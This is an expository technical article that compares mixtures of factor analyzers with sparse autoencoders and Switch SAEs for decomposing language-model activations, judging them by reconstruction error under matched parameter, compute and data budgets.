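# Comparing mixtures of local models with a single sparse dictionary for decomposing neural activations

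## A global sparse dictionary and a mixture of local models

Activation decomposition is a technique in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. It rewrites the numbers a network computes internally as a combination of simpler parts, in the hope that a person can name each part. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes every activation with a few directions from one large shared list. A newer alternative is a mixture of local models, which divides the space of activations into regions and describes each region separately. The two methods allocate their resources differently, so a fair comparison depends largely on how those resources are counted.

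An activation here means the vector of d numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one) or for one patch of an image. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, d is 768. Early interpretability work studied what each neuron, or single number in the vector, responds to. According to *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024), this work stalled because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated kinds of input activate the same one. One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions and stores them as directions that are almost at right angles. If so, a decomposition has to find better directions than the axes of the raw vector.

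### One dictionary for every activation

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck of sparsity. In the TopK version, which Mudide and colleagues use as their baseline, it amounts to two lines:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction and c a learned offset. The encoder E is a matrix that computes a score for each of M directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D has the M directions as its columns, each of length one, and sums them, weighted by the resulting scores. Training adjusts E, D and c to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂.

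The number of surviving directions is L0, and the set of them is the support. M is much larger than d. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, Mudide and colleagues train SAEs with 24,576 directions and vary L0 between 8 and 128. A vector of 768 numbers becomes a list of 8 to 128 directions, each with a strength. An older version, described in *Latent Terms* (2026), keeps the strengths non-negative and adds a penalty on their sum to the training loss. The number of active directions then varies from one activation to the next, so researchers report its average.

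The dictionary is global, meaning that any activation can use any direction, wherever in the space the activation lies. It doesn't record which directions belong together. This isn't a problem when a concept is a single direction, but some concepts have an internal shape. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) revisits the neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that detect curves at different angles. The angles form a circle. An SAE covers that circle with many separate directions, each active for a narrow range of angles, and the researcher has to notice that the ranges join up.

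### A centre and a few directions for each region

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language model activations cluster by meaning instead of filling the space evenly, and that a few degrees of freedom account for most of the variation within a cluster. It uses the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which goes back to *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996). MFA clusters data and reduces the dimension of each cluster in the same step. Doing both at once helps because different features may be correlated in different clusters, so the few directions that describe one cluster well may be useless for another.

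An MFA is a recipe for generating activations, and the recipe is the easiest way in.

1. Draw a component k out of K, with probability πₖ, its mixture weight.
2. Draw a short vector z of R coordinates from a standard normal distribution.
3. Compute x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The vector μₖ is the component's centre. The d × R matrix Wₖ holds its loadings, the few directions along which activations in this region vary. The noise ε is Gaussian and independent across dimensions, with diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Component k is therefore a Gaussian centred at μₖ with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, extended along R directions and thin in the others. Shafran and colleagues train MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components on activations from two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with R = 10 throughout.

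Decomposing a given activation means running the recipe backwards. The first thing to work out is which component it probably came from. Bayes' theorem gives the responsibility of component k:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N(x; μ, C) is the Gaussian density at x. The responsibilities are all between zero and one, and they sum to one. Next come the coordinates within each component. The best estimate is the posterior mean,

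ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

which is close to an ordinary projection of x − μₖ onto the component's subspace. It falls somewhat short of one, because step 2 makes coordinates near zero more likely than coordinates far from it, and the estimate takes that into account. The reconstruction is a weighted sum over components:

x̂ = Σₖ rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

Written this way, an MFA also has a dictionary. Its columns are the centres and loadings, K(1 + R) in total, or 88,000 for 8,000 components of rank 10. Unlike an SAE, an MFA restricts which columns an activation can combine, because a loading of component k contributes only to the extent that the activation belongs to component k.

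The two methods also have different training objectives. An SAE minimizes squared reconstruction error, while Shafran and colleagues fit their MFAs by maximizing likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the training activations. Comparing the methods on squared error therefore uses a measure that only the SAE was trained to minimize.

### Soft and hard assignment

The weighted sum above uses soft assignment, in which every component contributes in proportion to its responsibility. Hard assignment keeps only the component k with the largest responsibility and reconstructs the activation as μₖ + Wₖẑₖ. If a single responsibility is close to 1, the two reconstructions are nearly the same.

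The choice predates its use on neural activations. *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, a paper on a close relative of the MFA, points out that hard clustering makes the cost function non-differentiable. It adds that Hinton, Dayan and Revow had earlier avoided this problem by sharing responsibility for each data point among all the analysers.

Soft assignment is convenient for fitting, but it doesn't give a short description of an activation, since in principle every component takes part. Recent work doesn't always distinguish it from choosing a single component. Shafran and colleagues measure reconstruction error with the soft sum, then explain the result by saying that an MFA "commits to a single component"; in some of their later experiments they do pick the most likely component first. The difference may be harmless for reconstruction in practice, since Fel and colleagues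 report that cutting an MFA's code down to one component had no large effect on how well it reconstructs. But it matters a good deal when measuring the length of the code.

If two components each have a responsibility of one half, they are equally likely to have produced the activation. This is easy to misread as both being present at once, as two active SAE directions are.

### The subspace has meaning, its axes do not

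Replacing Wₖ with WₖQ, where Q is any R × R rotation matrix, doesn't change the covariance, because (WₖQ)(WₖQ)ᵀ = WₖQQᵀWₖᵀ = WₖWₖᵀ. The likelihood, responsibilities and reconstruction also stay the same, and only the coordinates change, from ẑₖ to Qᵀẑₖ. No amount of data can therefore distinguish Wₖ from WₖQ. Training determines the subspace that the columns of Wₖ span, but the individual columns depend on where the optimizer started.

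*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, handles this correctly. It represents a concept in an MFA by one whole component, the set of points μ + Wq for any coordinates q, and a concept in an SAE by a single direction. Directions in an SAE, unlike those within an MFA component, cannot be freely rotated into each other. TopK selects scores individually, so a rotation would spread one strong score over two entries and change which entries TopK keeps.

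A label on a single loading therefore deserves less trust than a label on a component. Shafran and colleagues label single loadings as semantic or syntactic when they survey what their MFAs contain, but when they compare MFAs with SAEs, they take the safer approach of judging whether the position within the subspace as a whole makes sense.

### From K-means to the SAE

K-means, the standard clustering algorithm, describes each point only by its nearest centre. A series of small changes turns it into an SAE. Some of these steps are well established. *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models* (Roweis and Ghahramani, 1999) derives factor analysis, principal component analysis, mixtures of Gaussians and vector quantization (the family that includes K-means) from one generative model. The recent designs add further steps.

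| Design | What one activation may use | Separate centre for each unit | Coordinates besides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | one centre | yes | none |
| MFA, hard assignment | one component | yes | R |
| Switch SAE | a few directions from one expert | no | L0 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | several blocks of b directions | no | b for each active block |
| SAE | any few directions | no | L0 |

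An MFA with R = 0, equal mixture weights and the same noise in every dimension assigns points exactly as K-means does. Adding loadings lets the model also describe a point's offset from the centre along the loading directions.

Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAE splits the dictionary among N smaller SAEs called experts. A router computes a probability for each expert and sends the activation to the most probable one, which uses a TopK step to select directions from its own list. The model multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability, which keeps the router trainable. Routing is hard, as in a mixture, but the experts share one offset, so an expert has no centre of its own. Each expert is also a sparse dictionary, whereas an MFA component is a small subspace used in full. With 128 experts dividing 24,576 directions, each expert holds 192, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the space.

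A block-sparse dictionary returns to a single global list of directions but groups them into blocks of b. Only the blocks with the largest norms are active, and all b coordinates inside an active block can take any value. Because the selection depends only on a block's norm, the axes inside a block can rotate freely, as in an MFA. Fel and colleagues choose the axes afterwards by running principal component analysis on what each block contributes. With b = 1, the block-sparse dictionary becomes an SAE whose coordinates may be negative. Many SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so they need two directions to cover both ends of an axis.

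Fel and colleagues describe the MFA as a block model with exactly one active block. The block can include the component's centre μₖ if we append it to Wₖ as an extra column and fix its coordinate at 1, as Ghahramani and Hinton did in their fitting procedure. Under hard assignment, a component of rank R is then a block of R + 1 directions. The main difference between the two families is that a sparse dictionary can have several active blocks, so it can represent an activation as a sum of unrelated parts.

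### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers, with d = 2 and an MFA with two components of rank 1. The first is centred at (4, 0) and varies vertically, with loading (0, 1). The second is centred at (0, 4) and varies horizontally, with loading (1, 0). The mixture weights are equal, and the noise variance is 0.25 in both dimensions. The SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), no offset, and an encoder that scores each direction by its dot product with the activation.

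Let the activation be (4.5, 1). The first component has variance 0.25 horizontally and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 vertically, so the activation's variance-scaled squared distance from that component's centre is 0.5²/0.25 + 1²/1.25 = 1.8. For the second component, the distance is 4.5²/1.25 + 3²/0.25 = 52.2. The ratio of responsibilities is exp((52.2 − 1.8)/2), or almost ninety billion to one in favour of the first component, so soft and hard assignment effectively coincide. The coordinate within the first component is 0.8, whereas a plain projection would give 1. The reconstruction is (4, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (4, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.29.

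The SAE's scores are 4.5, 1 and −3.5. With L0 = 1 it keeps the first direction and returns (4.5, 0), for an error of 1. With L0 = 2 it returns the activation exactly.

A second activation, at (2.5, 2.5), lies halfway between the components and gives each a responsibility of one half. The first component alone would reconstruct it as (4, 2), and the second as (2, 4). Hard assignment has to use one of these reconstructions, while soft assignment averages them to (3, 3), which is closer to the original activation but typical of neither region.

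| Method | What the code contains | Squared error at (4.5, 1) | Squared error at (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, same centres | 1 label | 1.25 | 8.5 |
| MFA, hard | 1 label, 1 number | 0.29 | 2.5 |
| MFA, soft | 1 free responsibility, 2 coordinates | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| SAE, L0 = 1 | 1 label, 1 number | 1 | 6.25 |
| SAE, L0 = 2 | 2 labels, 2 numbers | 0 | 0 |

With one label and one number, the MFA reconstructs both points more accurately than the SAE. It also stores more, with eight numbers for its centres and loadings, not counting the noise and the weights, against six for the SAE's directions. With a second active direction, the SAE reconstructs both points exactly, but any two non-parallel directions can reach every point in a plane. The soft MFA uses three numbers to describe an activation that has only two coordinates, and its reconstruction is still inexact.

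### Reconstruction error needs a budget

With enough capacity, both methods can lower their reconstruction error without explaining anything about the network. K-means with one centre for each training activation reconstructs the training set perfectly. A component with R = d spans the whole space, and an SAE that is allowed to use d independent directions at once can reach any point.

The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Fel and colleagues trained 96 configurations of each of three block-sparse designs on activations from DINOv3, a vision model, and found that reconstruction fidelity rose with the number of blocks, the number allowed to be active and the size of each block. They concluded that reconstruction alone cannot rank the designs. Shafran and colleagues also found that their MFAs' error fell as they added components. We therefore learn very little from comparing the errors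 of an MFA and an SAE unless the two have comparable capacity.

The right basis for comparing the models is open to dispute. One can hold fixed the number of parameters in each model, the compute it uses per activation, or the bits needed to transmit its description, and the choice can change which model does better. In Mudide and colleagues' experiments, for example, the Switch SAE reconstructs activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE when both use the same compute per activation, but worse when both have the same number of directions.

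## Matching the number of parameters

The simplest budget to hold fixed is the number of parameters, which are the values a model stores after training. This number is easy to calculate, but it depends on whether the encoder is counted.

### What each model stores

An MFA stores about K(1 + R)d numbers, because its centres and loadings are K(1 + R) vectors of length d. The mixture weights add only K more, and the noise adds only d, because Shafran and colleagues use one diagonal noise matrix for all components.

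An SAE with M directions has an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, each with Md entries. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public set for Google's Gemma 2 models, also have an offset for each direction and one for the reconstruction, but these add few parameters. The total is about 2Md parameters, half of them in the encoder.

An MFA doesn't need to learn an encoder, because the matrix that turns x − μₖ into coordinates can be computed from the loadings and the noise. The only substantial step is inverting an R × R matrix for each component. Storing these inverses takes KR² numbers, or 3.2 million for 32,000 components of rank 10, which is far fewer than the loadings contain.

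Matching total parameters therefore requires K(1 + R) = 2M. Matching decoder size requires K(1 + R) = M, which allows the MFA only half as many components. Counting the encoder makes sense when comparing the capacity available during training, since the encoder's parameters help decide which directions are active. Decoder size is the better measure of how much a person would have to interpret, because the decoder holds the directions or regions that need names.

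Sparse dictionaries also differ from one another in parameter count. The Grassmannian, one of the block-sparse designs from Fel and colleagues, uses the transpose of its decoder as its encoder. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, training therefore learns only the decoder's blocks (plus one scalar in the original design). With G blocks of b directions, it stores Gbd numbers. The "vanilla" design learns its encoder and decoder separately and stores 2Gbd numbers for a decoder of the same shape. On synthetic data with known factors, all three block-sparse designs that Fel and colleagues tried recovered between 0.93 and 0.97 of the variance of each factor's contribution, so doubling the parameter count with a separate encoder made little difference to recovery there.

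Gemma-2-2B has d = 2,304, so an MFA with 32,000 components of rank 10 has 32,000 × 11 × 2,304, or about 811 million, parameters. An SAE with 65,536 directions has about 302 million, of which 151 million are in the decoder. An MFA with 8,000 components has about 203 million, which is fewer than the whole SAE but more than its decoder. Matching the whole SAE would take about 11,900 components, and matching only the decoder would take about 6,000.

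### The reconstruction study

Shafran and colleagues compared the reconstruction error of their MFAs with that of SAEs at layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained MFAs of three sizes at each layer, twelve in total. For each MFA, they used K-means on a sample of 4 million activations to set the starting centres, then trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a public text collection.

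They used public SAEs rather than training their own. For Gemma these were the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,536 directions, and for Llama they came from *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar set for Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran K-means as a deliberately weak baseline. They then used each method to reconstruct 10 million activations from Wikipedia and measured the squared error, averaged over activations and over the d dimensions.

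| Model and layer | SAE | MFA-1K | K-means-1K | MFA-8K | K-means-8K | MFA-32K | K-means-32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

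These errors are in the units of the raw activations, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. All standard errors are below 0.0001.

Four of the paper's twelve comparisons contradict its summary that "Across all settings, SAEs achieve lower reconstruction error." The MFA has the lower error on Llama layer 8 at every size and on Gemma layer 18 at 32,000 components. A misplaced decimal point in the SAE's 0.023 would account for the discrepancy on Llama, but not the one on Gemma.

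The paper attributes the SAE's advantage to its freedom to choose different directions for each activation. This reasonably explains the eight comparisons the SAE wins, but it can't fully explain the results for Llama layer 8, where even K-means with 1,000 centres, which has no coordinates, has less than a third of the SAE's error.

### The same results with parameter counts

Shafran and colleagues don't report parameter counts. The counts below come from the formulas above, with R = 10 and K equal to exactly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096. The count for its SAE assumes 131,072 directions, the width that Shafran and colleagues give for their steering experiments, because they don't state the width for this experiment. The last two columns show each method's error divided by the SAE's error at the same layer.

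| Model | Method | Total parameters (millions) | Decoder only (millions) | Relative error, earlier layer | Relative error, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE | 302 | 151 | 1 | 1 |
| | MFA-1K | 25 | 25 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| | MFA-8K | 203 | 203 | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| | MFA-32K | 811 | 811 | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAE | 1,074 | 537 | 1 | 1 |
| | MFA-1K | 45 | 45 | 0.22 | 1.68 |
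| | MFA-8K | 360 | 360 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| | MFA-32K | 1,442 | 1,442 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

On Gemma layer 6, the SAE has lower error than the MFA however we count parameters. The largest MFA has 2.7 times as many parameters as the SAE and 35% more error. Llama layer 22 looks similar, where an MFA about a third larger than the SAE has 18% more error.

The results are much closer on Gemma layer 18, so it matters how we count parameters. The MFA with 32,000 components has 2.6% lower error than the SAE, but it uses 2.7 times as many parameters. With 8,000 components, its error is 1.8% higher. This is a near tie if we count total parameters, since the MFA is then a third smaller than the SAE, but a narrow loss if we count only the decoder, since the MFA is then a third larger. We can roughly estimate the error at matched sizes by assuming that it changes linearly with log K between the measured sizes.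 The MFA's error would then be about 0.5% above the SAE's at equal total parameters and about 4% above it at equal decoder size. The two errors would be equal when the MFA has around 14,000 components, or 360 million parameters.

Parameter counts also matter for the comparison with K-means. At equal K, K-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA's error, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that the loadings capture real structure. But K-means stores only one vector for each centre, against the MFA's eleven, so some of the gain might come from size alone. In their table, the MFA with 1,000 components has about a third of the parameters of K-means with 32,000 centres, yet it has lower error in three rows and ties in the fourth, at the precision they report. The loadings therefore seem to be a better use of parameters than extra centres, although the MFA also has ten coordinates for each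 activation, which K-means lacks.

### What parameter matching leaves open

The two methods learned from different data, so even an exact match in parameters wouldn't have made this a controlled comparison. *Llama Scope* used text from SlimPajama, cut documents to 1,024 tokens, and excluded from training the activations at the markers that begin and end a text. These markers might explain the strange result on Llama layer 8. An SAE that never saw them could reconstruct them very badly, and a few large errors can greatly increase the mean squared error. If one token in 1,024 were such a marker, an error vector of length about 280 on each marker would account for the whole gap between 0.023 and 0.004. This is only a guess, since Shafran and colleagues don't say whether their Wikipedia sample includes the markers. *Gemma Scope* also excluded them from training, and its SAE does well on layer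 6, so the explanation would require something unusual about the markers in Llama.

The Gemma Scope SAEs of this width also had more training data, at 8 billion tokens, or 80 times as much as each MFA. The SAE's advantage may be smaller than this ratio suggests, because more data stops helping at some point. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), 50,000 training samples were clearly too few for an ordinary SAE, but 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 gave almost the same results. Shafran and colleagues don't report how the MFA's results change with the amount of training data, so we don't know how much it would gain from more.

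L0 also affects reconstruction error, although it adds no parameters. Shafran and colleagues don't report it for the SAEs in their reconstruction study. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, varying both L0 and width. For one type with 32,768 directions, raising L0 from 64 to 256 active directions increased the share of variance explained from 0.858 to 0.883. That cut the unexplained share by about 18%, far more than the 2 or 3% that separates the SAE from the two larger MFAs on Gemma layer 18. Doubling the number of directions at an L0 of 128 lowered variance explained from 0.858 to 0.849. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to reconstruction error in this range.

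The encoding procedure also affects how much variance a dictionary of a given size explains. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several types of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with equally large dictionaries and about 32 active directions. A TopK SAE explains 0.90 of the variance, while MP-SAE, which picks directions one at a time based on what the earlier picks left unexplained, explains 0.96. However, 874 of MP-SAE's directions are duplicates, compared with 15 for TopK, so SAEs of the same width can differ a lot in how many distinct directions they contain.

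The MFA's rank, R, also has to be chosen. Shafran and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limit of ten dimensions per component, but they didn't vary R in the reconstruction study. With the same number of parameters, an MFA can have many components of low rank or fewer of higher rank. On Gemma, the SAE's 302 million parameters would be enough for about 11,900 components of rank 10, 6,200 of rank 20 or 2,600 of rank 50. One of the larger ranks may well do better, so the results at R = 10 don't establish the lowest error an MFA of that size can achieve.

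Bhalla and colleagues removed the difference in data by training an MFA and SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of The Pile. The MFA explained about 0.55 of the variance, against 0.84 to 0.96 for the ordinary SAEs. Its error is roughly three times that of a typical SAE, which explained about 0.85. This gap is much wider than the one Shafran and colleagues found at layer 22 of the same model. The mismatch in training data may have hurt Shafran and colleagues' SAEs, or Bhalla and colleagues' MFA may have been small. The table of SAE widths and sparsities omits the MFA, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

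### Activations far from the training data

Shafran and colleagues describe a weakness of the MFA that a larger parameter budget may not fix. An MFA models the distribution of the activations it was trained on. If a new activation lies in a region that was rare or absent in training, the MFA still has to assign it to a component, even when none fits, and the error can be large. Adding components improves coverage of the training distribution but does not guarantee a good fit outside it.

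The invented two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how this happens. At (4.5, 1), the component centred at (4, 0), which varies only vertically, gave a squared error of 0.29, against 1 for the SAE with a single active direction. If the activation moves to (8, 1), the MFA still uses that component and returns (4, 0.8), because the component can't vary horizontally. The MFA's error rises to 16.04. The SAE scales up its horizontal direction and returns (8, 0), so its error stays at 1.

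This problem can't be detected from the MFA's responsibilities. They favour the first component by more than 70,000 to one at (8, 1), because they only measure components relative to each other. The density p(x) is very low there, so anyone using an MFA on unfamiliar text should also check it. In 2,304 dimensions, a component of rank 10 can't follow an activation in 2,294 directions. An SAE doesn't have this restriction, but it may also fail on unfamiliar activations, as in the guess about Llama's markers. We can learn little about either kind of failure from a test on Wikipedia, because large text collections are full of similar prose.

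### Controls that would isolate the mixture

Comparing the MFA with K-means at equal K shows what the loadings add to a set of centres. Comparing it with a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of loadings for all activations, would show what the mixture adds. These two models can't be matched on parameters at this scale. On Gemma, a single factor analyzer with a full set of 2,304 loadings already spans the whole space, yet it has only 5.3 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest MFA here. It makes more sense to match them on rank. With ten loadings per centre in both models, each activation gets ten coordinates, and any difference in error comes from having many regions instead of one. Shafran and colleagues ran this control for their localization tests, where the mixture helped on one of the two benchmarks. They did not run it for reconstruction.

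The SAE also needs retraining on the same 100 million activations, over a range of L0, at the widths that match the MFA by total parameters and by decoder size. This works for large MFAs, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason for caution with small ones. Its SAEs have decoder columns that are mostly zeros, so an ordinary SAE with the same number of learned decoder values has far fewer directions. It may have fewer directions than the activations have dimensions, or even fewer than should be active at once, and would then be solving a different problem. The same would happen to an SAE matched to the smallest MFAs that Shafran and colleagues used for localization. On Gemma, an SAE with as many parameters as an MFA of 25 components and rank 10 would have about 137 directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

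*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats the parameter-matched SAE as a sanity check. Its main controls keep the number of dimensions, directions and active directions the same and change only the pattern of zeros in the decoder. A similar control for the MFA would use the 88,000 centres and loadings of the 8,000-component model as a dictionary, and let each activation use any eleven of them instead of one component's eleven. With the best choice of columns, the error can't be higher than that of the MFA with hard assignment, because the component's own eleven columns are still available. The drop in error would measure the accuracy lost by restricting each column to one component's region, although specifying any eleven of 88,000 columns also takes many more bits than specifying one of 8,000 components.

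## Matching training and inference compute

Two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of arithmetic to describe an activation. To encode an activation, a Switch SAE with 64 experts and 65,536 directions needs about a sixtieth of the arithmetic that an ordinary SAE with as many directions needs. An MFA needs about twice as much arithmetic as an SAE with the same total number of parameters.

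Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying a vector of length d by a matrix with M rows takes about Md multiplications and as many additions, or Md multiply-adds. Some papers count a multiply-add as two FLOPs and others as one, so their totals can differ by a factor of two.

Training compute is all the arithmetic done on the training activations, including computing the gradients. Mudide and colleagues estimate it as 6PD FLOPs per training step, where P is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of activations in the batch. Encoding compute is the arithmetic needed to encode each activation once the model is trained. Memory has to hold the parameters and, during training, the scores that the encoder computes. According to Mudide and colleagues, specialized code can take advantage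 of the zeros that TopK creates in every major part of training except the encoder's forward pass, which still has to score every direction. With such code, that pass limits training speed, and storing its scores limits the batch size.

### What it costs to encode one activation

An ordinary SAE scores all M directions, which takes Md multiply-adds. Reconstruction adds only L0 × d. A Switch SAE first scores its N experts and then the M/N directions of the chosen expert, which takes Nd + (M/N)d multiply-adds.

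The MFA takes a little more work. To find the responsibilities, we need the density of x under every component, which depends on x through the variance-scaled distance from the centre. A standard identity for inverting Cₖ gives

(x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) = (x − μₖ)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ) − vₖᵀ(I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹vₖ

where vₖ = WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ). All components share Ψ, so if we expand the first term on the right, xᵀΨ⁻¹x is the same for all of them. What remains is one dot product between x and the stored vector Ψ⁻¹μₖ. Computing vₖ takes R more dot products, one for each loading. Each component therefore needs (R + 1)d multiply-adds, and the whole mixture needs K(R + 1)d. The small R × R matrix adds about 100 per component when R = 10, against 25,344 for the dot products on Gemma-2-2B. The coordinates ẑₖ come almost free, because they are the same small matrix times vₖ.

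An MFA thus performs about one multiply-add per stored parameter during encoding, while an SAE performs one for every two, because it encodes with only the encoder half of its parameters. Their encoding compute is equal when K(R + 1) = M, which is also the condition for equal decoder size. The earlier estimate for Gemma layer 18 at equal decoder size therefore also applies at equal encoding compute, where the MFA would have about 4% more error than the SAE.

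This count assumes that the MFA evaluates every component, because Shafran and colleagues' definition of responsibility includes a sum over all K. A shortlist could avoid most of this computation by using the dot products with the centres to find the S nearest components, then evaluating the loadings of only those, for Kd + SRd multiply-adds. The table applies these formulas to Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, with MFAs of rank 10. The shortlist is hypothetical.

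| Model | Multiply-adds to encode (millions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 65,536 directions | 151 | 302 |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts sharing 65,536 directions | 19 | 302 |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts with 65,536 directions each | 151 | 2,416 |
| MFA, 1,000 components | 25 | 25 |
| MFA, 8,000 components | 203 | 203 |
| MFA, 32,000 components | 811 | 811 |
| MFA, 32,000 components, shortlist of 100 | 76 | 811 |

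The shortlist reduces the compute needed for the largest MFA more than tenfold, but it can miss the right component. In the invented two-dimensional example, the activation (4, 7) is closer to the centre at (0, 4) than to the one at (4, 0). But the component at (4, 0) is about 120 times as likely to have produced it, because that component varies vertically. A shortlist containing only the nearest component would therefore miss the right one. A longer shortlist makes this less likely and takes little extra compute.

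By the 6PD estimate, training the Gemma SAE on 8 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and training the largest MFA on 100 million activations took about 4.9 × 10¹⁷. The SAE used about 30 times as much training compute, or about five times as much if its training code fully exploited sparsity. The MFA's slightly lower error on Gemma layer 18 looks better when the models are compared by training compute than by parameter count. On layer 6, the MFA has 35% more error, and we can't tell how much of that gap more training would close.

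### How a Switch SAE learns to route

Mudide and colleagues borrowed their design from the Switch layer, which some large language models use to send each token to one of several sub-networks, called experts. Their router is a single N × d matrix with a learned offset, and a softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Picking the most probable expert isn't differentiable, so the gradient of the reconstruction error reaches the router only through pᵢ, the probability that multiplies the output of the chosen expert i.

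Without an extra training loss, a router may send most activations to a few experts. The loss N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ discourages this, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the batch that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. It equals 1 when the activations spread evenly and N when the router sends everything to one expert with probability 1. Reconstruction error wasn't very sensitive to the weight on this loss.

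Using the experts evenly suits the hardware, but it makes the Switch SAE less like a mixture. An MFA can give a large mixture weight to a common kind of activation and a small one to a rare kind. The balancing loss instead pushes a Switch SAE to divide the activations into groups of equal size, even if the natural clusters differ greatly in size.

### Equal compute and equal width

Mudide and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They trained each model on about 820 million tokens of web text. They compared their models with a TopK SAE with 24,576 directions and with two older kinds of SAE. They measured squared error and loss recovered, which is 1 if the language model predicts as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations and 0 if it does no better than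 with the layer set to zero.

In the FLOP-matched comparison, each expert in the Switch SAE has its own 24,576 directions. The Switch SAE scores about as many directions for each activation as the TopK SAE, but has 2, 4 or 8 times as many in total. It had lower error and higher loss recovered than all the other SAEs across the range of L0, and improved as the number of experts grew. In a separate test with L0 fixed at 32, Switch SAEs could often match the TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

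In the width-matched comparison, the Switch SAE divides the 24,576 directions among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. It does far less arithmetic than the TopK SAE, but has higher error and lower loss recovered. It still mostly beats the older kinds of SAE.

Mudide and colleagues also tested other layers and parts of GPT-2, and Gemma-2-2B, with 8 experts, equal width and an L0 of 64. Some of the results are below. Attention and MLP outputs are what a layer's two main parts add to the residual stream.

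| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 2, MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
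| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

The differences on the residual stream look small partly because both methods explain nearly all the variance. On Gemma, the Switch SAE leaves about 15% more variance unexplained than the TopK SAE. The differences are much larger on attention and MLP outputs. On the MLP output of layer 2, explained variance hardly changes but loss recovered falls by 0.187, so comparing variance alone would have missed most of the decline.

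Mudide and colleagues report a reduction in FLOPs of "up to 128x", but this leaves out the router. Its parameters are insignificant, as they say, at no more than 0.3% of the total, but it accounts for a much larger share of the arithmetic. With 128 experts, encoding an activation means computing 128 router scores and 192 direction scores, or 320 scores instead of 24,576, which is a reduction of about 77 times. With N experts and M directions in total, the number of scores is N + M/N, which is smallest when N is the square root of M, about 157 here. Adding experts beyond that point increases the computation needed for encoding.

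### Duplicated directions

A Switch SAE does worse than a TopK SAE of the same width, and Mudide and colleagues suggest this is because its experts have to duplicate one another's directions. Only one expert works on each activation, so a feature that occurs in many kinds of text needs a copy in every expert that handles such text. To look for copies, they counted the decoder directions whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9. The TopK SAE had essentially none, while 5 to 10% of the directions in the Switch SAEs had such a neighbour. The share was smaller at larger L0.

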